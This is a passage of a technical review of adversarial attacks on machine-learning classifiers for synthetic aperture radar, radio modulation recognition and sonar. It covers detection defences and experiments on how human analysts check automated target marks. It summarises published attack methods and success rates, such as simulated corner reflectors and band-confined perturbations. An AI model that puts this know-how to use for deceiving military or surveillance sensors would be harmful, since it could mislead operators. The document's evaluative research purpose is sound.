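*SAR-PATT* (2024) describes a related attack, also using RaySAR. Its test collection combined the ten MSTAR vehicle types with a car, a jeep and a van. The average success rate across three objects and six networks was 97.87%. The paper describes this result as "in the physical world", but both the object and the radar were simulated. The phrase means that the attack changed the simulated object's surface rather than the image's pixels, but a reader could easily mistake the experiment for a field trial.

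Most of the earlier reflector studies had also assumed that the attacker knows which direction the radar will look from. This is a large advantage because a reflector that is bright from one side may be almost invisible from another. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *SAIPAS*, though their attacker still knows the radar's technical specifications and, in the main test, everything about the classifier. They calculated how each reflector's echo would vary with the viewing angle, passed the echo through a simulated SAR imaging process and added the result to measured MSTAR chips.

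Four reflectors fooled the classifier 69.1% of the time over the full range of viewing angles. Four randomly arranged reflectors succeeded only 7.4% of the time, so extra bright spots alone rarely fooled the classifier. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, although Lemeire and colleagues note that more reflectors would be harder to hide. When the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector succeeded 99.2% of the time, but the attacker had designed it for the same image used in the test. When the attacker's estimate of the angle could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate was 47.3%.

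Chips with random arrangements and chips with arrangements designed to mislead the classifier both contain added bright spots, but the classifier is likely to mislabel only the second kind. A reviewer who sees the spots may correctly conclude that an object is present but has no obvious way to tell from the picture whether its arrangement would mislead the software.

### What "imperceptible" means in a SAR image

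SAR researchers use "imperceptible" in at least two ways that differ from its meaning for photographs.

In their 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues cap the amount by which any pixel may change and treat the cap as a guarantee that people will not notice. The same change may be more or less visible depending on the grey scale, the screen and the surrounding speckle, so a limit on pixel values does not guarantee that a reviewer would miss it.

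The other use, as in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, refers to how hard SAR images are to interpret. The reflectors may still leave a visible mark. Lemeire and colleagues describe one that "creates a bright spot" on the image while deceiving the classifier. They also argue that the difficulty of reading SAR images "diminishes the need for visual subtlety". On this view, the attacker can leave the change visible because the viewer will not recognize it as out of place.

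A reviewer can fail in different ways. They might miss the bright spot, mistake it for part of the vehicle, or find it suspicious but still be unable to name the vehicle. The last case is the reverse of what usually happens with photographs, where a reviewer can name the object but doesn't notice the alteration.

Published figures often show the original chip, the reflectors alone and the altered chip side by side, which can make the changes look easier to spot than they would be in use. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* points out that only the altered chip would exist in practice. A reviewer might have an older image of the same place, but would seldom have one of the same vehicle from the same angle without the reflectors.

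These claims about human vision are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. In 2022 Peng and colleagues reported "satisfactory visual stealthiness" alongside example images. Peng, Ye, Cui, Lemeire and their respective colleagues did not test whether people could see the changes or identify the vehicles. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* offers tools for human decision-makers but reports no tests with them. Fazlija and colleagues, by contrast, showed their altered photographs to viewers.

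The claims also tend to be about people in general. Peng and colleagues (2022) remark that a non-expert struggles to make out the details of SAR targets. This is plausible, but the person reviewing an automated identification may have months or years of practice with such images.

### Software that warns the reviewer

*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* proposes a warning for cases in which the reviewer can't see the problem. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of likely values for each internal weight instead of one fixed number. The software classifies the same chip many times, drawing new weights on each run, and calculates how much the answers disagree:

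I = H(average answer) − average of H(each answer)

Each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each vehicle type. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly an answer spreads its probability over the types. Suppose half the runs give 100% tank and half give 100% truck. The average answer is 50% tank and 50% truck, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate answer has an entropy of 0, so I = 1 bit. If every run instead gives 50% tank and 50% truck, both parts of the formula equal 1 bit and I = 0. An ambiguous chip can therefore have a low I. A high I means the answer depends on which weights the software drew, which tends to happen with chips unlike those in the training data.

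The researchers tested three networks on sets of 500 attacked and 500 untouched chips, with one, two or three reflectors on each attacked vehicle. The software flags every chip whose score exceeds a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the software wrongly flagged 10% of untouched chips, it caught 66% to 86% of attacked ones. When it wrongly flagged 20%, it caught 81% to 92%.

Half of the chips in each test had added reflectors, but attacks would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use. If an adversary tampered with 10 of every 1,000 vehicles imaged by the radar, the software at the 10% setting would correctly flag seven to nine of them, along with 99 untouched vehicles. The reviewer would get about 12 to 15 false warnings for each genuine one, and could easily learn to dismiss the warnings. The researchers also set the threshold using sample chips from the same type of attack they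 then tested. An adversary who knew about the detector might design reflectors that keep the disagreement low.

After a warning, the software highlights the pixels that most influenced the label. When it highlighted 100 pixels, just over 1% of the chip, they covered 89% to 94% of reflectors if each vehicle carried one and 69% to 80% if each carried three. With ten pixels, coverage ranged from 24% to 74% across the tests. The method does not suit attacks that spread tiny changes over the whole image, because no small group of pixels is responsible for the wrong label.

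These figures come from attacked chips only. The software always highlights the chosen number of pixels, so after a false alarm it would mark something on an untouched vehicle, perhaps a turret or a hatch. A reviewer would then have to decide whether the highlighted feature belongs there, which takes the skill in reading SAR images that the researchers say people lack.

Another defence is to train the classifier on attacked chips. In 2022 Peng and colleagues did this with simulated reflectors. One network's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 80.8% against one reflector, and from 8.1% to 46.3% against three. Training the network on small pixel changes gave almost no protection against reflectors. Even the network trained on reflectors mislabelled more than half of the chips in the three-reflector test, so a reviewer would still have many errors to catch.

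### No demonstration against a working radar

All of these success rates come from experiments run on computers. Lemeire and colleagues state that, when they wrote, nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR recognition system and the literature contained no validated flight test. Their statement concerns attacks designed to exploit a trained classifier. Decoys and false radar echoes are older techniques with their own evidence.

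Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024) make much the same criticism in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*. They conclude that existing methods achieve only "pseudo-physical-domain" attacks, because these methods apply the physics of radar reflection to finished images instead of building it into the imaging process. Cui and colleagues addressed part of this problem by simulating the whole process, but their vehicles, radar and training images were all artificial. Lemeire and colleagues used measured vehicle images and simulated only the reflectors, so neither experiment put a real reflector and a real vehicle in front of the same radar.

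The difference could matter a great deal. Lemeire and colleagues list several effects that their simulation leaves out:

- Radar waves can bounce between the vehicle and a reflector before returning, which creates echoes that neither would produce alone.
- The vehicle can block the beam or cast a shadow over a reflector. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how many viewing angles the attack covers.
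- Real aircraft stray from their planned paths, and real surfaces and backgrounds are uneven.

The attack also needs precise positioning, and some of the calculated positions might obstruct moving parts or sensors on a real vehicle. The arrangement may stop working if the vehicle moves relative to its background. These problems are serious because random arrangements worked only 7.4% of the time.

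A real attack might still work, although no one has demonstrated one. Corner reflectors are cheap and need no power, and earlier measurements agreed closely with the method that Lemeire and colleagues used to calculate the reflectors' echoes. The reflector, vehicle, ground, radar and classifier have not been tested together. Until they are, 69.1% is best read as a measure of the classifier's weakness under favourable conditions, not as an adversary's chance of success in the field.

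The classifiers were also trained on unusually narrow data. Lemeire and colleagues note that all MSTAR images of a given type show the same physical scene from different angles. A network trained on these images may rely on accidental details that a classifier with more varied training would not. An operational classifier might be harder to fool, or it might have different weaknesses that the MSTAR experiments cannot reveal.

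### From a fooled classifier to a fooled reviewer

For a false label to get past a reviewer, the attack has to fool the classifier and the reviewer has to accept the result:

P(false label accepted) = P(classifier fooled) × P(reviewer accepts, given that the classifier was fooled)

The SAR experiments estimate only how often the classifier is fooled. The published results don't show how often a human reviewer would accept the false label, so they can't establish how many attacks would get past both. With a success rate of 69.1% against the classifier, about 7% of attacks would get through if the reviewer accepted 10% of the false labels, and about 62% if the reviewer accepted 90%.

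These experiments also count every wrong label as a success, although some would be much easier for a person to reject than others. In 2022 Peng and colleagues found that each vehicle type was mislabeled mainly as one of two to five others. A bulldozer, for example, was usually labeled a truck, an anti-aircraft gun or a tank. A reviewer could catch many such errors without noticing any reflector if they seem absurd to a trained eye, but would struggle to correct them if people confuse the same vehicles.

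The reviewer's task also differs from the classifier's. The classifier receives a small image chip and must choose from a fixed list of vehicle types. A reviewer may be able to look at the surrounding road or camp, compare earlier images, answer "unknown" or ask for another pass, any of which could expose an error that is invisible in the chip. But the reviewer also sees the classifier's label, and a high-confidence label of "tank" may influence how they read an ambiguous shape.

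Measuring how well human reviewers perform would require a different experiment. Trained readers would identify vehicles in altered and unaltered images, with and without the classifier's label, and would not be told which images were altered. Their answers would show whether they could identify the vehicle, whether the added reflections made them suspicious, and how often a wrong label changed their minds.

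## Experiments that fool radio and sonar classifiers

Radio researchers ask whether the intended receiver can still decode the message after an adversarial perturbation, which they can measure. They seldom ask whether a person could see the perturbation. But the person reviewing a classifier's label is usually not the intended recipient, and may have a plot that shows neither the message nor the perturbation. Sonar researchers still discuss whether people could see or hear a perturbation, and they have run far fewer experiments.

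### Identifying a signal's modulation

Most of the radio experiments attack automatic modulation classification, in which software identifies a signal's modulation scheme. A digital transmitter sends a series of symbols, each a short stretch of wave with a particular phase and amplitude. Common schemes differ in how many kinds of symbol they use:

- BPSK uses two phases, so each symbol carries one bit.
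- QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol.
- 8PSK uses eight phases and carries three.
- 16QAM varies amplitude as well as phase to make 16 symbols, which carry four bits each.

An eavesdropper has to know a signal's modulation scheme to turn the wave back into bits. In many experiments the adversary is the transmitter, which perturbs its own signal so that the eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the scheme while a friendly receiver still gets the message. A human reviewer here works on the eavesdropper's side.

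*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguishes this arrangement from two others. In one, an intruder in the eavesdropper's computer adds the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. In the other, a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the eavesdropper's antenna, so the attacker can't easily line up the two.

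### The receiver as judge

Flowers and colleagues judge attacks by the bit error rate rather than by human perception, because an adversary gains little by hiding the modulation if the perturbation also ruins the message. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) uses much the same standard and allows distortion that a receiver can filter out or correct.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, instead treat a perturbation as imperceptible if it is no stronger than the background noise. The two standards can give opposite results. In one test by Flowers and colleagues, a perturbation with about 40% of the signal's power and more than ten times the noise power had no noticeable effect on the bit error rate of a BPSK signal.

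BPSK tolerates this perturbation because its symbols are far apart. If they are at +1 and −1 and the receiver decides each bit by the sign, a perturbation that moves a symbol from +1 to +0.6 leaves the bit correct. At the same average power, 16QAM uses levels of about ±0.32 and ±0.95 in each of its two I/Q streams. The nearest decision boundary is then only 0.32 away, so the same shift of 0.4 could turn one symbol into another.

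### A correct message with a wrong label

Flowers and colleagues tested a neural network that classified signals into 11 modulation types, using 128 complex samples at a time. When they altered its input directly, a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power reduced accuracy below that of random guessing. Ordinary noise had to be about six times as powerful as the perturbation to reduce accuracy as much.

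A further simulation had the transmitter perturb its own signal. With the 40% perturbation, the classifier's accuracy on BPSK fell to about 0% when the eavesdropper had good reception. A weaker perturbation, with 16% of the signal's power, still fooled a well-placed eavesdropper nearly every time, and the transmitter needed only about 2 dB more power to keep its original bit error rate. For QPSK, the transmitter needed about 4 dB more power, or two and a half times as much, to cut the classifier's accuracy below 20%.

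The denser modulation schemes had more bit errors. With the 40% perturbation, the friendly receiver got about 16% of 16QAM bits wrong even without noise. An adversary would have to accept a garbled message, add error correction or use a weaker perturbation.

The wrong labels may also be hard for a reviewer to reject. In one example, the classifier mislabelled a BPSK signal as another scheme in the same broad family. In another, it labelled a 16QAM signal as 64QAM, a similar scheme with more symbols. Neither label would seem absurd to someone expecting a digital data link.

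### What happens over the air

A perturbation that works in a file may fail after transmission. Flowers and colleagues simulated three effects that a real receiver would introduce:

- **Noise.** With moderate reception, the classifier correctly identified 20% of BPSK signals carrying the 16% perturbation, which had fooled it almost completely with good reception. Noise weakened attacks on three of the four schemes they tested.
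- **Timing.** The eavesdropper doesn't know where the adversary's 128-sample blocks begin. In one test, starting four samples late raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%.
- **Frequency.** A receiver never tunes to exactly the right frequency. An error of 0.1% of the sampling rate was enough to raise accuracy on altered signals by about 10%.

These results suggest that the smoothing test for SAR chips could be adapted to radio. Software can classify several copies of one recording, each with a slightly different start time or frequency, and report whether the label changes. As with SAR chips, a stable label would not rule out an attack. Adding noise made no difference to the individual 8PSK and 16QAM examples that Flowers and colleagues examined, and some attackers use universal perturbations, which work on many signals and don't depend on exact timing.

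Flowers and colleagues simulated the whole transmission in software. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) instead tests a perturbation broadcast from a separate transmitter. The attack targets programs that look for drones' radio signals in spectrograms, using methods developed for finding objects in photographs. The paper presents this as the first physical attack on detectors of this kind and notes that most earlier radio work altered digital spectrograms or attacked classifiers.

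These detectors use spectrograms, which an operator can also view. If such an attack hid a drone from the software, an operator who watched the spectrogram without waiting for an alert might still see the drone's transmission.

### Statistical tests for altered signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller study how a jammer meant to disrupt BPSK transmissions could detect that a transmitter had disguised them. They use the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power, whose typical values depend on the modulation. Distance weakens the peak and the average equally, so the ratio changes less during transmission than the raw amplitude does.

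Their test compares two groups of recordings. Each recording contains 1,024 samples, or roughly 100 symbols. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the groups' distributions of the ratio and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. A very small p-value suggests that the groups differ. The table shows p-values for altered recordings against genuine ones, and for two groups of genuine recordings as a control.

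| Modulation | Altered and genuine, 50 recordings | Both genuine, 50 recordings | Altered and genuine, 200 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 0.0000000015 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | 0.0000000002 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |

With 50 recordings, the test could not separate altered 16QAM signals from genuine ones. When it compared two groups of genuine BPSK signals, it gave a p-value so low that it should occur by chance only about once in 230 comparisons. An alarm threshold of 0.01 would therefore have raised a false alarm. Results were clearer with 200 recordings, but the test then evaluates a batch of about 20,000 symbols, so a reviewer can't use it to check whether one short transmission was altered.

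Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller also applied the test to the classifier's own uncertainty. Their network assigned nearly all its probability to one modulation scheme for genuine signals and spread it more widely for altered ones. With 50 BPSK recordings, the p-value was about 10⁻²², far stronger evidence than the power ratio gave. Both tests used synthetic signals and a simple attack that was not designed to evade them.

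*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) describes a system that rejects a signal if no modulation type scores above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. They tested it against universal perturbations designed with full knowledge of the classifier, and it withstood stronger ones than an unprotected classifier did. An operator can take a rejection to mean that the label is unreliable, but needless rejections could outnumber justified ones if attacks were rare, as with the SAR warnings.

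A more recent defence tries to repair the signal before classifying it. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to remove noise from signals, using a stored dataset with 24 modulation types. Under a standard attack, accuracy was at least 20.58% higher in relative terms than when the classifier was trained on altered signals. For example, a gain of that size would raise accuracy from 50% to about 60%. Strong cleaning damaged genuine signals, while light cleaning left part of the perturbation in place.

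Cleaning could also hide signs of tampering in the original recording, because the network moves every input towards the clean signals it learned from. A plot of the network's output could then look normal, so a reviewer would need access to both the original and the cleaned versions.

### What an operator might see

A spectrogram does little to help an operator check a modulation label. Flowers and colleagues simulated BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM transmissions with the same symbol rate and filter, so each filled about 17% of the recorded band. The four modulations would look almost identical on an ordinary spectrogram, with or without an attack.

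The perturbation itself may leave a trace. Standard attack methods spread its energy across the whole recorded band, including frequencies that the signal doesn't use. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, tested such perturbations at 1% of the signal's power, on signals 18 dB stronger than the noise. If both the noise and the perturbation were spread evenly, the background would rise by

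10 log₁₀(1 + 10^(−20/10) / 10^(−18/10)) ≈ 2.1 dB

while the signal was present. An operator who compared the background before and during the transmission might notice this, but it would be easy to miss in one noisy plot.

Wen and colleagues also passed the altered signals through a filter that removed frequencies outside the signal's band. The table shows how often each attack changed the label for signals in a stored dataset of 26 modulation types.

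| Attack | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimal power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% |
| Attack confined to the signal's band | 92.8% | 90.2% |

Filtering more than halved the success of the four older attacks but barely affected the one that Wen and colleagues had designed to survive it. Their attack would also leave less of a trace in the empty parts of a spectrogram. They assumed that the attacker had knowledge of the classifier, and they left the effects of fading during transmission to later work.

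Earlier researchers had begun to reduce such traces. In *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020) noted that attacks designed to preserve the message distorted the signal's spectrum, and found a way to keep the spectrum closer to its original shape. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020) also reports weaker perturbations outside the main band than in previous work, although some remained.

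*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) describes radar interference that survives filtering because it shares the radar's frequencies. Concentrating the energy in a narrow band makes the interference easier to detect with equipment that measures the power in each band. The paper then proposes a version intended to avoid this check too.

Other plots may show more than a spectrogram does. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller plotted the I/Q samples of a QPSK signal before and after an attack and could barely tell them apart by eye, but the change was more pronounced in a plot of amplitude. In a BPSK example from Flowers and colleagues, the message occupied only one of the two I/Q streams, and the perturbation stood out as a box-shaped wave in the other. A real receiver would first have to correct the signal's phase, or the message would leak into both streams.

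Wen and colleagues argue that people can't accurately measure how well a perturbation is hidden by looking at the waveform, because noise and interference also change it. Wen, Flowers and Kokalj-Filipovic assessed altered signals with calculations, receivers and classifiers, but did not test human operators. Their remarks about what a plot shows are their own impressions of a few examples.

### What decoding and measurement add

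For a message to get through, the transmitter must leave enough of the signal intact for a receiver to decode it. An eavesdropper can therefore check the classifier's label by trying to decode the signal. If the label is QPSK, for example, software can try decoding the signal as both QPSK and BPSK to see which gives a valid message.

Many message formats include a checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the message. Random bits would match a 16-bit checksum only about once in 65,536 attempts, so if demodulating the signal as BPSK produced a series of valid checksums, that would be strong evidence that the classifier's QPSK label was wrong. The reviewer would not need to see the perturbation or know how it fooled the classifier.

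The check requires knowing the message format and receiving the signal clearly enough. The intended receiver may know timing details, error-correcting codes and encryption keys that the eavesdropper lacks. It may also be much closer to the transmitter, so a low bit error rate at that receiver doesn't guarantee one at the eavesdropper's antenna.

An operator who doesn't know the format can still measure the signal. After correcting for timing and frequency, software can plot each symbol's phase and amplitude as a point. BPSK symbols should form two clusters and QPSK symbols four, although a strong perturbation may smear the clusters.

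Wong and colleagues describe older modulation classifiers that relied on signal features chosen by experts, some of which can also serve as checks. For example, squaring a signal doubles its phases. BPSK's phases of 0 and 180 degrees become 0 and 360 degrees, which are equivalent, so the phase changes disappear and a sharp line appears in the spectrum. QPSK's four phases become equivalent only when the signal is raised to the fourth power. A perturbation that leaves the phases readable should also leave much of this pattern, but the attack experiments did not test whether an operator could use it to catch a false label.

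A second measurement is less useful if the adversary has planned for it. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies classifiers that identify individual transmitters. An eavesdropper who combined time and frequency information could still identify a transmitter if its signal perturbation was designed without knowledge of this method, but misidentification became more likely when the perturbation was designed to counter it.

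Decoding can confirm that a signal is BPSK, but not that the transmitter is where or what it appears to be. A false satellite navigation signal, for instance, may decode perfectly.

### Attacks on sonar images

There is much less research on sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work on the reliability of sonar software and found only four papers on adversarial attacks, three on imaging sonar and one on passive sonar.

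Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, used a standard model of how a rough surface scatters sound to break each image into three physical quantities. They then altered these and computed a new image. On a dataset with three categories of image, a one-step version of the attack cut the accuracy of a well-trained network to 7.31%, and a version that made repeated changes cut it to 0%. When they tried to produce a particular wrong label, they succeeded about 97% of the time.

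This resembles the SAR experiments that added simulated reflectors to stored images. The changes follow a physical model, but nobody altered the actual seabed or sound. These changes could be harder for a reviewer to question than random pixel noise, because a change in apparent seabed material or slope might look natural.

*ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector meant to find walls in side-scan sonar images. A small underwater vehicle had collected the images along walls in the harbour of Porto de Leixões, Portugal. The test data had 148 clean images, another 98 taken near the surface in windy weather, and 551 taken in a storm. Aubard and colleagues later added perturbations to the stored images and searched for the smallest change that would make the detector fail.

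When every pixel could change slightly, the median threshold for a successful attack was 0.73% of the pixel's brightness, or about one brightness level for a mid-grey pixel on a 256-level screen. Training the detector on altered images raised the median to 1.37%. In a second test, which darkened selected horizontal lines, training raised the median from about 4.6% to 6.4%. These thresholds are estimates, because the search stopped after two minutes if it had not found a successful attack.

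Training the software against changes to every pixel reduced false detections on the clean images from 76 to 15, but it also reduced the share of real walls detected from 82% to 54%. A reviewer who relied on the software's marks would have fewer false ones to dismiss but would have to find more of the walls unaided.

The darkened lines imitate a real fault. During the storm, the sonar sometimes came out of the water and left black lines across the image, and the survey by Aubard, Madureira and colleagues reports that the detector missed walls as a result. Unlike a change of one shade, these lines are obvious to anyone who looks at the image, but reviewers may miss them if they examine only images in which the software found something.

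### Attacks on passive sonar

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, used two collections of real ship recordings. They took 1,440 five-second segments from ShipsEar, in five classes including background noise, and 10,000 segments of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs from DeepShip. They converted the sound into Mel-spectrograms, which space frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and altered the spectrograms before giving them to four neural networks.

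Without an attack, all four networks scored above 90% on ShipsEar. The table shows their accuracy under the weakest and strongest versions of the more effective attack, and how far the perturbation's power was below the signal's. ResNet and DenseNet mainly use local patterns in the spectrogram, while STM and UATRT can compare distant parts of it.

| Network | Weakest: perturbation below signal | Weakest: accuracy | Strongest: perturbation below signal | Strongest: accuracy |
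|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 23.9 dB | 83.8% | 16.3 dB | 6.9% |
| DenseNet | 21.8 dB | 53.1% | 16.9 dB | 2.8% |
| STM | 24.1 dB | 23.3% | 19.4 dB | 18.7% |
| UATRT | 22.6 dB | 8.1% | 17.1 dB | 0% |

In the weakest version, the perturbation had less than 1% of the signal's power. ResNet lost little accuracy, but UATRT failed on more than 90% of segments. The original scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers divided the recordings into segments before assigning the segments to training and testing, so segments from one ship's recording could have ended up in both groups.

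Feng and colleagues describe the altered spectrograms as nearly indistinguishable to a human observer and the perturbations as imperceptible to human hearing. They support this with example pictures and the power ratios in the table, but they report no tests with viewers or listeners. They acknowledge that stronger perturbations produced visible specks.

The claim about hearing is especially weak. The attack changed the spectrogram, a picture computed from the sound, so an operator wearing headphones would have heard the original recording. If an attacker could change only the spectrogram file, a reviewer could check it against the original audio. To change what the operator heard, the attacker would have to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound, which requires phase information that the spectrogram leaves out. A low power ratio wouldn't guarantee that the change was inaudible either,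 because people can hear a faint tone at a frequency where the ship makes little noise.

The networks often mislabelled tankers as cargo ships, an error that would be difficult to catch by ear or eye because the two can sound similar. Feng and colleagues also mapped which parts of each spectrogram influenced the label. They found that DenseNet gave weight to background noise, much as the SAR networks gave weight to the ground around a vehicle.

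### No tests in the water

None of the four sonar papers in the 2024 survey tested an adversarial perturbation by sending it through water. The harbour images and ship recordings were real, but the researchers changed the data on a computer afterwards. The papers by Aubard and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues report no tests with sonar operators.

Water would probably make these attacks harder. Sound reaches a sonar by several paths, including reflections from the surface and the seabed, and it mixes with noise from animals, weather and the vessel carrying the sonar. An attacker's sound would have to work despite these reflections and noise, and still line up with the echo or engine noise it was meant to alter. In the radio simulations, a delay of four samples noticeably weakened an attack. An attacker could try to account for these effects, as radio researchers have done, but the sonar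 experiments don't show whether that would work.

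## How well trained people read radar and sonar images

The closest evidence on how often a person would accept a classifier's wrong answer comes from studies in which people read SAR images, including some in which software had marked the wrong objects. Nobody in these studies manipulated the radar data to deceive the reader, but the results still indicate how well people can tell a target from something else in a SAR image and how willing they are to overrule the software.

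### Analysts checking a machine's marks

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, tested 25 current and former military analysts. The researchers pasted 10 to 18 radar images of vehicles from the MSTAR collection into each background scene, matching the direction of the radar shadows. A T-62 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a BTR-60 personnel carrier counted as targets, but a ZIL-131 truck and a D-7 bulldozer did not. The analysts practised on single vehicles, with a tone after each mistake, then searched 72 images and marked every target they found.

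Red ellipses around some of the vehicles simulated the output of automatic target recognition (ATR) software. The ellipses covered 80% of the targets, but 20% of them were around vehicles that weren't targets. Analysts knew the ellipses were about 80% reliable and were told to examine every vehicle, including those without an ellipse. They gained a point for each target they marked and lost one for each mistake.

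Five of the 25 participants did so poorly that Setter and colleagues judged their knowledge of SAR targets to be superficial and left them out of the main analysis. The results therefore describe only the 20 better performers in a group whose members had all done this kind of work.

The other 20 had a hit rate (the share of real targets marked as targets) of 78% to 80%, depending on the display, and a false alarm rate (the share of non-targets marked as targets) of 26% or 27%. The software's marks clearly affected the analysts' decisions. Analysts accepted 84% of the targets that the software had marked with an ellipse, but also about 40% of the trucks and bulldozers it had wrongly marked. The overall false alarm rate includes these vehicles, so the rate for unmarked trucks and bulldozers must have been lower than 26% or 27%.

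Of every 100 vehicles the software marked with an ellipse, 80 were targets and 20 were not. At these rates, an analyst would accept 67 of the targets and 8 of the others. The share of errors would fall from 20% of the marked vehicles to about 11% of the accepted ones, but the analyst would reject 13 real targets to remove 12 false ones.

Targets without an ellipse were harder to find. Out of every 100 targets, 80 had an ellipse and 20 did not. Analysts found about 79 in total, 67 with an ellipse and 12 without, which is about 84% of the marked targets and 60% of the unmarked ones. If an adversary hid a target from the software, an analyst who searched the whole image might still find it, but would be less likely to than if it were marked.

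Setter and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of nine of the analysts as each searched eight images. The analysts never looked at 52 of the vehicles, or about 6%. They skipped vehicles marked with ellipses as often as unmarked ones, so the ellipses did not cause the omissions. They returned to some vehicles they had already examined, which suggests that they lost track of where they had looked. Of the vehicles they did look at, they spent longer on marked ones (3.6 seconds) than on unmarked ones (2.7 seconds).

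For half of the images, the analysts could open a window with a photograph, a SAR image and sketches of each vehicle type. The window made no measurable difference to hits or false alarms. This may be partly because, when an analyst opened it for a wrongly marked truck, it first showed one of the three target vehicles, chosen at random, and the analyst had to scroll to reach the truck. Analysts also lost interest in it. Those who had already done the main experiment looked at it for 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for those who had not. Setter and colleagues write that the window tended to slow people down, but their table shows slightly shorter average times per vehicle with it (3.7 seconds versus 4.0 without it for one magnifying tool, and 4.6 versus 4.7 for the other).

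Some of the analysts' suggestions would have added evidence about the scene. They asked for a radar image of the same area from another time, an ordinary photograph of the area, and radar views of vehicles from several angles.

### Separating skill from readiness

Someone who calls every vehicle a target will find all the targets and also raise a false alarm on everything else, so a hit rate means little by itself. Researchers therefore often use d-prime, which measures how well an observer separates targets from non-targets, apart from any general readiness to say "target". The formula is

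d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about +1 and 16% gives about −1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, so their d-prime is 0.

For all vehicles in the 2008 experiment, the hit rate was about 79% and the false alarm rate about 26.5%:

d′ = z(0.79) − z(0.265) ≈ 0.81 + 0.63 ≈ 1.4

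For vehicles with an ellipse, the rates were 84% and about 40%:

d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.99 + 0.25 ≈ 1.25

An observer with a d-prime of 1.4 and no bias toward either answer would recognise about 76% of targets and correctly reject the same share of non-targets. At 1.25, both figures would be about 73%.

A second quantity, c, measures the leaning:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

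Response bias is 0 when readers lean neither way and negative when they lean towards saying "target". It was about −0.09 for all vehicles and −0.37 for those marked with an ellipse. If only d-prime had changed, the false alarm rate would have risen from 26.5% to about 30%. Most of the rise to 40% therefore came from readers being more willing to say "target". This was reasonable, because four out of five marked vehicles were targets, but it helps an adversary who can produce a false mark.

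The small fall in d-prime does not show that the ellipses made analysts see less clearly. Across all vehicles, the presence or absence of an ellipse is useful evidence that raises the overall score, but it can't help to tell apart vehicles that all have one. The 40% figure is also approximate, and d-prime would be 1.3 at 38% and 1.2 at 42%.

A larger problem with both estimates is that they use group averages. A proper analysis would calculate d-prime from each analyst's own rates and then average the results. Pooling the rates first usually gives a lower d-prime when analysts differ in skill or caution, and it gives no margin of error.

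### When analysts know how far to trust the marks

Setter, Marciano and colleagues calculated d-prime directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007). They gave 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force three sets of 12 images with simulated ATR marks, and truthfully told them that 80%, 50% or 33% of the marks in a set were correct. For comparison, the analysts also searched unmarked mirror images of each set.

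| Reliability of marks | Hit rate with marks | Hit rate without | False alarm rate with marks | False alarm rate without | d-prime with marks | d-prime without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 27.3% | 17.7% | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 33% | 52.4% | 65.9% | 20.8% | 25.8% | 1.33 | 1.08 |

Analysts called more vehicles targets, both correctly and incorrectly, when they knew the marks were fairly reliable, and fewer when the marks were unreliable. The effect of the marks on d-prime did not differ significantly between the three sets, so Setter and colleagues concluded that reliability changed how readily analysts said "target" but not how well they recognised one. With only 12 analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest change in ability.

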